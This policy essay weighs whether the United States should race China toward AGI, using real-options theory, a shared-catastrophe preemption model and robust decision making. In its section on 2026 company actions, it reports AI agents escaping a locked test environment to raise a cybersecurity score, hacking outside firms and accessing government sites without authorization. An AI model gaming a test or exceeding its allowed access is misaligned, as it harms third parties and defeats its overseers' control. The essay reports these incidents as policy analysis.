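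Trump's own statements have mostly favored speed. In July 2026 he said that the United States was well ahead and had to build more energy infrastructure to stay there (IANS, *Trump vows to keep US ahead of China in AI*, 2026). In September, the month he signed the voluntary accord, he dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). At a summit in Shenzhen in November he called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements to manage, but opposed any "globalist regulation" of it (Hürriyet Daily News, *US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, 2026). On December 3 his officials met the six companies that had signed the accord. The White House said the companies agreed to hire outside auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord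 on Thursday*, 2026).

The administration's actions fall well short of the mobilization the commission proposed, and some run counter to it. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. But a government that believed coming second would be a disaster would be unlikely to offer its rival these chips.

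The companies that would have to race are hesitating too. In September both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to slow down, and OpenAI also halted training runs for its most advanced models.

### How long a lead lasts

Coming first is worth less if the second country arrives soon afterward with most of the same abilities. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the frontier by about four months. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

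Neither figure measures how far China is from AGI. Epoch's estimate covers open models, some of which aren't Chinese, and Chinese developers may keep their best models private. The institute's figure covers one kind of skill, whereas AGI would have to do most of the cognitive work that people do. A secret state project wouldn't affect either number. Both also measure how long followers take to match a level others have reached, which may be a poor guide to how long they would need to reach a level nobody has.

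Following is easier than leading, especially for a developer that can train its model on a stronger model's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models now perform near the frontier, but that much of this apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. A developer that relies on copying could stay four months behind for years without ever being able to take the lead.

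This makes a sudden Chinese lead less likely, which weakens Kuiken's argument. It also reduces what the United States would gain by moving faster, because a faster American laboratory would give its followers a better model to copy. Outright theft would shorten the American lead further. Brundage thinks the leading companies are far from ready to stop skilled state hackers, and that other states will therefore be close behind even if the United States stays ahead. He expects those states to be limited mainly by the computing power they have for adapting and running AI.

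A lead in computing power may last longer than a lead in models. A US commission found a significant gap in computing power between the United States and China and attributed it mainly to American export restrictions, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). Chinese firms had partly got around the restrictions by using Nvidia chips remotely, through data centers in countries such as Malaysia. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this.

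### What first place is worth

Even a four-month lead might be decisive if AI took over the work of improving AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two countries follow the same path six months apart and that AGI makes research ten times faster. When the second country reaches AGI, the first will have done five years of research at the old pace. If research then keeps getting faster, the gap in ability keeps growing.

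The follower is still only six months behind on the calendar, though, because its research speeds up as well. The lead is decisive only if the leader can use its temporary advantage to stop the follower or settle the contest some other way. The follower might also steal the results, and both countries might run short of chips, electricity or time for experiments long before research became ten times faster.

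CNAS doubts that AGI would automatically give a state power. The state would have to apply it to specific valuable tasks, at a reasonable cost compared with other ways of doing them, and sometimes this would prove unworkable. CNAS considers how AGI could affect economic growth, influence over information, military strength, politics and human control of AI. Some of these effects could hurt the country that built AGI first, which might lose control of its system or face political turmoil at home. CNAS also advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first, which makes sense only if a country could recover from coming second.

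CNAS calls its analysis informed speculation. Part of this disagreement comes from the commission's higher standard for AGI. A country with a system that met that standard could use it to work out how to turn research into factories and weapons, and would probably do so much faster.

Nuclear weapons limit what even a very large advantage could achieve. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI would give no country a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, nor a perfect defense against them. Nobody could test such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from networks. A state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead still couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, the United States could lose markets and influence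 by coming second, but would be much less likely to lose its independence. However, Karl Mueller writes in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so a government that wrongly expected a disarming attack might still strike first.

The first country to invent AGI also may not be the one that gains most from using it. The USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the commission's research group, describes how China can collect industrial data by using AI throughout its factories. Open models reduce the computing power this takes. Even successful controls on training chips might therefore not stop China from building advantages in its physical economy.

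The case for racing depends heavily on the value of second place. In the illustrative version of the RAND game, first place was worth 100, second place was worth 40, and the added danger subtracted 30. Suppose China is as likely to be racing as to be moving at an ordinary pace, and may also not be seeking AGI. Racing then never has the higher expected value, whatever the chance that China isn't seeking AGI. If second place is instead a disaster worth −200, the gain from speed rises from 12 to 60, and racing is better as long as that chance is below 60 percent.

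An official who thinks the US could never recover from coming second can therefore favor racing while believing that China probably isn't racing. This argument is stronger than Kuiken's because it doesn't require planners to ignore probabilities. But it depends on a guess about how bad losing would be, and a system powerful enough to make losing a disaster may also make haste more dangerous. If it made haste five times as harmful, racing would again never have the higher expected value.

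### Keeping a lead without mobilizing

Much of this case is an argument for being ahead of China, and the United States can stay ahead without rushing to build AGI. It can keep advanced chips from China, protect American models from theft and copying, and build more power plants. None of these steps requires a lab to move people or computing power away from safety work, so they aren't racing in the sense used here.

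Suppose such measures raised the American chance of coming first by ten percentage points. In the RAND game with second place worth 40, that would raise the expected US payoff by 6, without the added danger of racing. Racing while China moved at an ordinary pace would gain 12 from speed but lose 30 to danger. The measures have drawbacks, including lost chip sales and the risk of provoking China. They would also gain the United States little if China weren't competing.

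Measures to keep American AI technology from China have more political support than a Manhattan Project has attracted. Lau and colleagues report that in late 2026 the leaders of both parties in the House backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. The House Homeland Security Committee recommends sharing information about threats and penalizing anyone who illicitly extracts capabilities from American models. CNAS, which is much more doubtful about the value of winning, also wants to ensure that American resources and technology don't help China develop AI.

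Power plants and chip factories also help with the worry that intentions change faster than capabilities. They take the longest to build, so starting on them early lets the government decide later whether to mobilize. All-out mobilization is worth the extra danger only if these measures would leave the American lead too short and the few months gained by rushing would decide who wins. Kuiken's advice to expect a surprise from China doesn't establish either condition.

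## The case for waiting, and what a rival does to it

A government that builds power plants now and decides later whether to mobilize for AGI is paying to keep a choice open. Economists have a well-developed theory of what such choices are worth. Under this theory, waiting is usually better when a mistake would be permanent and better information is on the way, so people who want to put off the most dangerous steps toward AGI can cite it. But economists first developed it for decisions without a competitor, and China could use an American delay to get ahead.

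### Choices that can't be undone

Kenneth Arrow helped found this theory with *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher 1974), which considers whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it untouched. A developer who waits can still build later, but one who builds can't restore the area if people turn out to treasure it. Waiting is therefore worth more than a comparison of average costs and benefits suggests. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. The OECD calls the extra value of waiting quasi-option value, and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

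An example with invented figures shows where the extra value comes from. A project costs 100 and will pay either 200 or 40, with equal odds. A planner who must decide today expects a payment of 120, so investing is worth 20. A planner who can wait until the payment is certain will invest only if it is 200. She then makes 100 half the time and nothing otherwise, so waiting is worth 50, which is 30 more than investing today.

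Waiting is worth 30 more only because it lets her avoid the bad outcome, in which she would have lost 60. If the good outcome paid 300 instead of 200, investing now would be worth 70 and waiting would be worth 100, so the difference would still be 30.

Waiting or slowing down has this value only if people use the time to learn something useful, either about making AGI safe or about what China is doing. The economist Pauli Murto studies uncertainty that passive waiting doesn't resolve at all. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher's result assumes that people learn at the same rate whether or not anyone develops the land. This is doubtful for AGI, because researchers learn a good deal about safety by building and testing models. A country that stopped all development might learn very little.

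### How good a project has to be before it is worth starting

Most projects don't reveal their value on a set date. Their value moves up and down from year to year, and the investor has to decide when it is high enough. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck worked through this problem in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, which treats the chance to invest as a financial option with no expiry date. In an earlier paper, Pindyck describes an irreversible investment as "killing" the option, because the investor can no longer wait for news and reconsider. A project therefore has to cover the value of this lost option as well as its own cost, *I*. The rule is to invest once the project's value reaches the threshold

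*V\** = *β* / (*β* − 1) × *I*

where

*β* = ½ − (*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² + √[((*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² − ½)² + 2*r*/*σ*²]

Here *r* is the interest rate and *σ* is volatility, a measure of how widely the project's value swings in a year. The payout rate, *δ*, is the income the investor gives up each year by not having the project yet, as a share of the project's value. As long as *δ* is above zero, *β* is above 1 and the threshold is above *I*.

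If *r* and *δ* are both 4 percent, the formula simplifies to *β* = ½ + √(¼ + 0.08/*σ*²). With 20 percent volatility, *β* is 2 and the threshold is 2*I*, so it is best to delay a project that costs 100 until it is worth 200. With 40 percent volatility, *β* is about 1.37 and the threshold is about 3.7*I*. McDonald and Siegel (1986) found in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* that, for reasonable parameter values, it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs.

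A higher threshold doesn't always mean a later start, because a value that swings more widely may also reach the threshold sooner. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment Timing in a Real Options Model* (Wong, 2020) cites the economist Sudipto Sarkar's finding to this effect. A higher payout rate, *δ*, also weakens the case for waiting. In the first example, raising *δ* from 4 to 8 percent lowers the threshold from 2*I* to about 1.4*I*. For AGI, the payout would include cures and economic growth that arrive later if development is slower.

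On this theory alone, the case for delaying AGI looks very strong, because its value is extremely uncertain and some of the possible mistakes are permanent.

### What a rival takes away

A rival might take the prize while the planner waits. In the small example, waiting is worth 50 if the prize is still there and nothing if it is gone. If the chance of losing it is *q*, waiting is worth 50 × (1 − *q*), which is more than 20 only while *q* is below 60 percent. A larger prize lowers this limit. If the good outcome pays 300, waiting is better only while *q* is below 30 percent.

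A rival has a similar effect on Dixit and Pindyck's threshold. Suppose that it is equally likely to take the prize at any moment, that it takes five years on average, and that a planner who has already invested is safe. This adds 0.2 to the *r* in the last term under the square root. The results, with interest and payout rates still at 4 percent, are:

| Volatility | Threshold with no rival | Threshold with a rival |
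|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4*I* | 1.2*I* |
| 20% | 2.0*I* | 1.3*I* |
| 40% | 3.7*I* | 1.8*I* |

Waiting still has some value, but much less. The planner now goes ahead once the project's value exceeds its cost by a modest margin, even when that value is very uncertain.

Irreversibility can be a reason to act as well as a reason to wait. The OECD notes that the benefits a policy protects and the money spent on it may both be impossible to recover. The American choice about AGI also has a possible permanent loss on each side, since a country may be unable to take back an unsafe AGI after deploying it, or to regain a lead it loses by waiting. Delay protects against the first loss but makes the second more likely, so whether to wait depends on how large and how likely each loss is.

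China's aim affects the second loss directly. The table below returns to the small example and, for illustration, puts the chance that the United States loses the prize by waiting at 30 percent if China keeps an ordinary pace and 70 percent if it is racing.

| China's aim | Chance of losing the prize by waiting | Value of waiting | Value of investing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not seeking AGI | 0% | 50 | 20 |
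| Ordinary pace | 30% | 35 | 20 |
| Racing | 70% | 15 | 20 |

Waiting is worse than investing now only if China is racing. Its largest regret is therefore 5, compared with 30 for investing now. If China is certainly competing, waiting has the higher expected value unless the chance that China is racing exceeds 75 percent.

This result assumes that losing the prize is no worse than never having had it. If coming second also does 100 of damage, waiting is worth only 5 against an ordinary competitor and −55 against a racing one, and investing now is better against both. A disaster, the other permanent loss, can reverse the result again. If the bad outcome is a disaster that does 200 of damage, instead of a payment of 40, investing now loses 100 on average and waiting looks much better. But this assumes that the planner escapes the disaster by waiting, and she might not if a rival's system could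 cause the same disaster.

### A race in which the catastrophe cancels out

David Tan, a finance researcher, builds a model around this problem in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which he first released in 2025 and revised in May 2026. Two countries are developing AGI, and either can deploy it at any time. The one that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend, and it produces a value *V*. The follower gets a share *S* of this value and the leader gets the rest. If the system is misaligned, each country suffers a loss of *D*. The expected payoffs are:

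Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines. A country deciding whether to lead or follow subtracts one line from the other, and *D* disappears. It prefers to lead as soon as

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*)

A country with no rival would compare deploying with doing nothing. It would go ahead only if its own payoff were above zero, which requires

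*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*)

This second threshold rises with *D*. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region". There, each country deploys first even though it expects a net loss from deploying, because following would be worse.

Suppose, with invented figures, that *V* is 100, *I* is 10, *D* is 500, the chance of alignment is 80 percent and the follower gets nothing. The leader's payoff is then −30 and the follower's is −100. Each country would rather lead, even though both would be better off if nobody deployed. The suicide region runs from a *V* of 12.5 to 137.5. If the catastrophe is twice as bad, the lower limit stays the same and the upper one rises to 262.5. The greater danger makes neither country more cautious and only widens the range of values at which they deploy at an expected loss.

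The race gets worse if a country trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its system has an 80 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's only 70 percent. Leading is then worth an extra 50 to it, because it thinks its own system is less likely to cause the catastrophe. With these figures, it would deploy even a system with no economic value to stop its rival from deploying one first. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Officials who would rather the US had AGI than China may reason similarly.

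Tan proposes two remedies. Under private liability, the leader would post money before deployment, perhaps in escrow, and lose it for deploying an unsafe system. Only the leader bears this cost, so it doesn't cancel out. If the liability is 2*D*, or 1,000 in the example, the leader waits until deployment benefits the two countries in total. The liability is twice *D* because the catastrophe harms both countries. Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller sum would still raise the threshold somewhat.

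The liability formula applies only if the system turns out to be misaligned. Under Tan's practical proposal, the leader would forfeit the money for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. Because this penalty is guaranteed, it can be smaller, and 200 would be enough in the example.

The second remedy, prize-sharing, would guarantee the follower part of the gains, for instance through a treaty. In the example, the follower's share would have to be about 48 percent to bring deployment back to the level that is best for the two countries combined. With a share that large, neither country would have much reason to hurry to be first.

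Liability would be difficult to apply between countries because no authority could collect it from both Washington and Beijing. Washington could impose it on American companies alone, but they would then slow down while Chinese developers kept going. Sharing the prize would require each country to trust the other to hand over almost half of it after winning.

### When the size of the catastrophe matters again

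The follower's payoff in this model is what a country gets if its rival deploys. The model doesn't include the possibility that both countries wait. In Tan's words, the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred".

Removing that assumption changes the result. Suppose that if the United States waits, China may or may not deploy, and that both countries get zero if neither does. With the figures above, deploying is worth −30 to the United States, and waiting is worth −100 if China deploys. Deploying is therefore better only if the chance that China would deploy is above 30 percent. That threshold rises to 65 percent if *D* is 1,000 and 93 percent if *D* is 5,000. A worse catastrophe now calls for more caution, because the United States has to be surer that China would deploy anyway.

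In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, as in Tan's, the shared cost doesn't affect a country's choice when its rival is racing. But the RAND model reaches a different result because both countries can choose Baseline and avoid that cost, which makes mutual restraint stable if the danger is large enough. Tan says the RAND game describes the choice before a race begins, while his own describes a race already underway. The two models agree about what to do against a rival that is certain to race, but neither can be used to determine whether the US faces one.

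Tan also assumes that the race is close to winner-takes-all. This assumption matters less if the rival is sure to deploy. With the original figures, the follower would have to receive about 44 percent of the prize before a country preferred to hold back, because the cost of deploying is so small compared with the prize. If the rival might not deploy, the follower's share matters a great deal. Deploying first is then the better choice only if the chance that China would deploy exceeds 30 percent when the follower gets nothing, or 91 percent when the follower gets 40 percent of the prize.

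The evidence that AGI would be winner-takes-all is thin. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says a country's strength also depends on factors such as manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics.

Katzke and Futerman reject a race even though they accept that winning would bring a very large advantage. They also warn that racing could undermine liberal democracy, which is part of what the United States would be trying to protect.

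### If China isn't racing

Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In a standoff, a country that holds its fire survives, so more destructive weapons make both sides more reluctant to strike. If China had no plans to deploy AGI, the US government's position would be closer to the standoff than to the race. It would avoid the catastrophe by waiting, at least until another competitor appeared.

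It could also use the time. In Tan's model, the chance of alignment rises with the length of safety research, *t*, along the curve

*π* = 1 − e^(−*λt*)

where *λ* is the speed of learning. With *λ* at 0.3 a year, the chance is 26 percent after one year, 78 percent after five and 95 percent after ten. Keep the value of AGI at 100, the cost of deploying at 10 and the loss from catastrophe at 500, with nothing for the follower. A country that is sure its rival is about to deploy will go first after only four months of research, when its system has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. A country with no rival won't even break even until it has done research for a little over six years. At 4 percent interest, its best date is after about 13 years, because until then each further year reduces the danger by more than the delay costs.

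The exact dates mean little because they depend on an invented speed of learning and on Tan's assumption that a system with no safety research behind it is almost certain to be misaligned. But the gap between four months and 13 years comes entirely from whether there is a rival. If the US raced when China wasn't competing, it would give up nearly all the safety it could gain by waiting.

Washington would have to know that it had time to wait. Tan expects that the leader could ignore the race and weigh costs and benefits normally if reliable monitoring showed that a rival would be unable to deploy AGI for a long time. He suggests tracking computing power and having third parties audit safety. Such monitoring would help even if China wanted AGI, as long as it was far from having it.

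The same monitoring could be dangerous later. If a country that is behind learns that its rival is about to succeed, it may deploy an unsafe system before it loses everything. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with prize-sharing, so that a country facing defeat has less reason to take that risk.

### The advocates of slowing down

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for help building the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories worried that automating AI research could speed up progress so much that no one could understand or control the results. They said that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy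 time" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing down, which nobody has now. They didn't call for a stop or a pause. Their request is very close to a real option. They also wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The request is compatible with Tan's gloomy view of a race, because they want to change the conditions of the race before asking anyone to hold back.

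Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He came to this view reluctantly. He writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In real options terms, he believes the payout rate is high but waiting is still worth it.

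According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he changed his mind because he believes AI systems are starting to help build their successors, and because he was alarmed by an incident in which OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their task. He thinks misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months. In his view, an "extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, partly because researchers can learn so much about alignment from today's models. This answers Hanemann's point about learning, since developers would keep building and studying models while they slowed down.

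Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek wider coordination. He also insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and supports chip restrictions and better protection against model theft. He is trying to raise the value of waiting, so that more is learned during the delay and the United States is less likely to lose its lead.

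Amodei published a second essay on November 30, calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves among Amodei's proposals. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the proposals aren't enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

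The two men could both be right about how much time helps. In the example above, waiting two more years after year five cuts the chance of misalignment from 22 to 12 percent, but getting it down to 1 percent would take about 15 years in all. A country with a lead of a year or less could wait the two extra years at some risk. To wait long enough to reach 1 percent, it would need an agreement or a rival that wasn't competing.

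The United States might keep some of its lead if it slowed down, because Chinese developers learn from American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow that work closely. If American companies released their models six months later, Chinese developers would have about six months' less work to learn from, so the gap might not change much. According to the article, limits on American computing power would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

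If this is correct, waiting is less likely to lose the prize than people who favor racing suppose. But delaying releases doesn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies, so it does little to reduce the danger that worries Amodei most.

### What AI companies did in 2026

In 2026, AI companies made their own choices about waiting, while facing close competitors and with a lot of money at stake. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chief executive Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

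OpenAI gave more details in August. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that for two weeks the company had stopped one kind of training on models meant for release while it secured its research systems and expanded monitoring. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Heath's (2026) *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* adds that the company moved resources to safety, so it was doing more than waiting.

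In September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after agents accessed government websites without authorization. The company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to need more pauses as the technology developed (Teknisk Ukeblad, *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*). A few days later it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems told NPR that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026).

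These pauses are some evidence against the bleakest reading of Tan's model, in which waiting has almost no value during a race. Tan predicts that "warning shots", smaller disasters that reveal the danger, won't slow a race unless they change what the players stand to gain or lose. The Hugging Face breach did lead OpenAI, a front-runner, to slow down. But OpenAI was responsible for the breach and risked its own reputation and legal position, the kind of private loss that Tan expects to deter players. A danger that fell equally on every company might not have had the same effect. The training pause that OpenAI described in August was also short, and PYMNTS contrasts OpenAI with Meta, which was pressing ahead.

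Anthropic had moved in the other direction in February, when it dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Real options theory implies the same policy for a company that considers losing its position very damaging, since a rival is less likely to overtake it during a pause if its lead is large. The policy also leaves the least time for safety when the race is closest.

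Companies that want to slow down have asked for help with this problem. Their employees appealed to the federal government in the July statement. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws told the companies to agree on a common pace themselves. In a statement posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers wrote that coordinated efforts are probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

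None of this is strong evidence about how countries would behave. A company's closest competitor may be another American company, under the same laws and with many of the same investors, and a two-week pause risks little. A government that slowed AGI for a year or more would be relying on a rival whose laboratories it can't inspect and whose plans it doesn't know.

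## How robust decision making tests a policy against many futures

Robust decision making (RDM) lets a government test its own policies even if it can't inspect its rival's laboratories. According to RAND's *Air Force Capability Development Planning*, analysts run a model over hundreds to thousands of sets of assumptions. In the worked model of racing and monitoring, the assumptions changed one or two at a time. RDM changes them all together, because a policy may withstand each setback separately but fail when two occur at once.

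### From a question to a set of futures

At the start of an RDM study, analysts work with the people who have to make the decision and those likely to dispute it. Together, they list the uncertainties they can't control, the policy levers available, the measures of success, and the relationships that connect the uncertainties and levers to results. These relationships usually take the form of a computer model.

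Lempert demonstrates the method with an early study of climate policy, which compared four strategies using carbon taxes, subsidies for low-carbon technology, both, or neither. The model simulated businesses choosing between energy technologies and learning from one another's experience. Thirty of its inputs were uncertain, including how fast the new technologies would get cheaper and how much harm warming would do. The measures of success were the value of the world's economic output and emissions in the middle of the century.

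Next, the analysts test every strategy against many futures. Nobody can try every combination of 30 inputs, so the climate researchers used a search program to pick 1,611 futures that differed from each other as much as possible. Each had to match actual economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000, but their projected emissions for the middle of this century still differed by up to a factor of ten.

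The analysts then score the results. They can calculate regret, or set a minimum standard and calculate the share of futures in which a policy meets it. A minimum standard makes sense when the policy must meet a fixed requirement, such as a city's need for drinking water. Regret is more useful when the futures differ so much that a fixed standard would be too easy to meet in some and nearly impossible in others. Many studies combine the two by counting the futures in which a policy's regret stays below a limit.

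In the climate study, taxes alone and the combination consistently did better than the other two strategies. Taxes alone were best where new technology spread easily and warming did little harm, and the combination was best elsewhere. The combination was more robust because it did only slightly worse than taxes alone where taxes alone were best. The researchers then had a program search for plausible futures that would overturn this conclusion, and it found none.

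### Finding the futures in which a policy fails

Officials need to know what a policy's failures have in common, and a list of a thousand failures isn't much help. Analysts look for these common features through scenario discovery, which *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) defines as identifying the combinations of inputs for which a proposed policy does worse than the alternatives.

The monitoring policy from the worked model can serve as an example. The figures are again invented. As before, coming first is worth 100, watching costs 2, and the false alarm rate is 10 percent, but four things now vary:

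| Uncertainty | Values |
|---|---|
| China's aim | Racing, ordinary pace, not seeking AGI |
| Value of coming second | 80, 40, −200 |
| Added danger from racing (*c*) | 10, 30, 60 |
| Chance of detecting a racing China | 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% |

These values combine into 108 futures. Suppose a policy fails in a future if its regret there is more than 10. Racing from the start is worth 60 more than Baseline if China is racing, coming second is worth −200 and the chance of detection is 50 percent. Monitoring misses half of that gain and lowers the payoff by another 2, so its regret is 32 and it fails. Across all 108 futures, monitoring passes in 88, Baseline in 76 and racing in 68.

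Monitoring therefore fails in 20 futures. Analysts use scenario discovery to find a short description of these futures, and they judge the description by its coverage and density. Coverage is the share of the failures that fit the description, so a description with low coverage misses many of them. Density is the share of the futures fitting the description in which monitoring fails, so a description with low density also includes many futures in which monitoring succeeds.

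| Description | Futures that fit | Failures among them | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coming second is worth −200 | 36 | 17 | 85% | 47% |
| The same, and China is competing | 24 | 17 | 85% | 71% |
| The same, and *c* is 10 or 30 | 16 | 14 | 70% | 88% |

Adding the condition that China is competing, whether by racing or at an ordinary pace, raises density without leaving out any more failures. Adding the condition on *c* raises density again but leaves out three more failures, so analysts and officials have to decide whether a more precise warning is worth missing them. In a real study, software proposes the descriptions. One common program starts with all the futures and repeatedly removes slices in which failures are rare.

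An analyst who changed one assumption at a time might have missed the problem. If the worked model starts with its original figures and a China that isn't seeking AGI, no single change makes monitoring fail. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) lists this as a weakness of one-at-a-time tests, which can't show how uncertainties compound.

Eight of those 17 failures happen when China is keeping to an ordinary pace, which makes the second description slightly surprising, since monitoring is meant to protect the United States against a China that is racing. In those eight futures, coming second is bad enough to justify hurrying even against an ordinary competitor, so a government that waited for signs of a race would be waiting for a race that wasn't going to happen.

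The next step in RDM is to revise the policy and test it again. Suppose better intelligence raised the chance of detection to 90 percent in every future. That would remove 12 of the 20 failures but leave these eight, because in those futures there is no Chinese race to detect. The United States could instead speed up whenever it had evidence that China was competing at all. With the same 90 percent chance of detection, this would remove the eight remaining failures but create 16 new ones, in futures where coming second is tolerable and racing is too dangerous to be worth it.

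A third version would speed up against an ordinary competitor only if coming second would be a disaster. This policy fails in none of the 108 futures, provided that Washington can tell which kind of future it is in, which it may not be able to do. Still, the test identifies more specifically what Washington needs to find out. Besides better intelligence on China, it needs to know whether a country that came second could recover.

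### Buying weapons for unknown wars

American defense planners face a similar problem when they buy weapons for wars they can't foresee. Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, applied RDM to the mix of munitions that aircraft launch. They put a fast model for assigning weapons to targets inside a program that explored many thousands of possible 20-year sequences of military campaigns.

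The 20-year sequences let the researchers test how a stockpile would perform if one war followed another, whereas conventional planners might look only for the best stockpile for one expected war. The researchers found one strategy that was robust over a wide range of futures. Its robustness depended on both the mix of weapons and the rules for replacing used weapons after each campaign. The robustness of an American AI policy may likewise depend as much on what the government would do after a surprise as on the pace it sets at the start.

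The study was a proof of concept. It is evidence that the method can handle a large military problem, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon bought better weapons as a result. RAND had been working on the subject since the 1990s, when Brooks, Bankes and Bennett carried out a case study for the Air Force, *Weapon Mix and Exploratory Analysis*. *Defence Strategy Under Deep Uncertainty* (2020), from the British defense ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, sets out a project to demonstrate such methods on one or two defense policy problems.

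### Assumptions, signposts and switching points

RDM borrows from assumption-based planning, a method RAND developed earlier to help the US Army adjust its plans after the Cold War. That method needs no simulation. Planners search a written plan for its load-bearing assumptions, the ones that would make the plan fail if they were wrong, and then ask which of these could realistically prove wrong during the plan's lifetime.

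The monitoring policy has at least two such assumptions: that the United States would detect a Chinese race, and that it could still catch up afterward. For each one, planners look for three things. A shaping action, such as an inspection agreement to aid detection, makes the assumption more likely to hold. A hedging action, such as keeping chips and electricity in reserve, prepares for its failure. A signpost is evidence that the assumption is beginning to fail. For example, if a defector revealed a large Chinese AGI program that American intelligence had missed for two years, Washington would have to stop relying on detection, even if that program had already closed.

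Adaptive pathways is a method for plans that may have to change several times. For each policy, planners estimate the conditions under which it would stop working and map which other policies would still be available at that point. For example, a town's flood wall might be high enough until the sea has risen 50 centimeters. If a higher wall takes ten years to build and the sea is rising 2 centimeters a year, the town has to start building by the time the sea has risen 30 centimeters.

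The same arithmetic applies to an American lead in AI. Suppose an ordinary pace is acceptable while the lead is at least three months, the lead is shrinking by two months a year, and mobilization takes a year to have any effect. The government would have to start mobilizing when the lead fell to five months. These figures are invented. Estimates of the actual lead differ by several months, so a real threshold would need a wide margin for error.

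A map of pathways also shows which early steps close off later ones. For example, a government that moved most safety researchers to other work so it could race couldn't quickly return to restraint, and one that let its chip factories decline couldn't quickly mobilize. Planners can compare policies partly by how many later options each leaves open.

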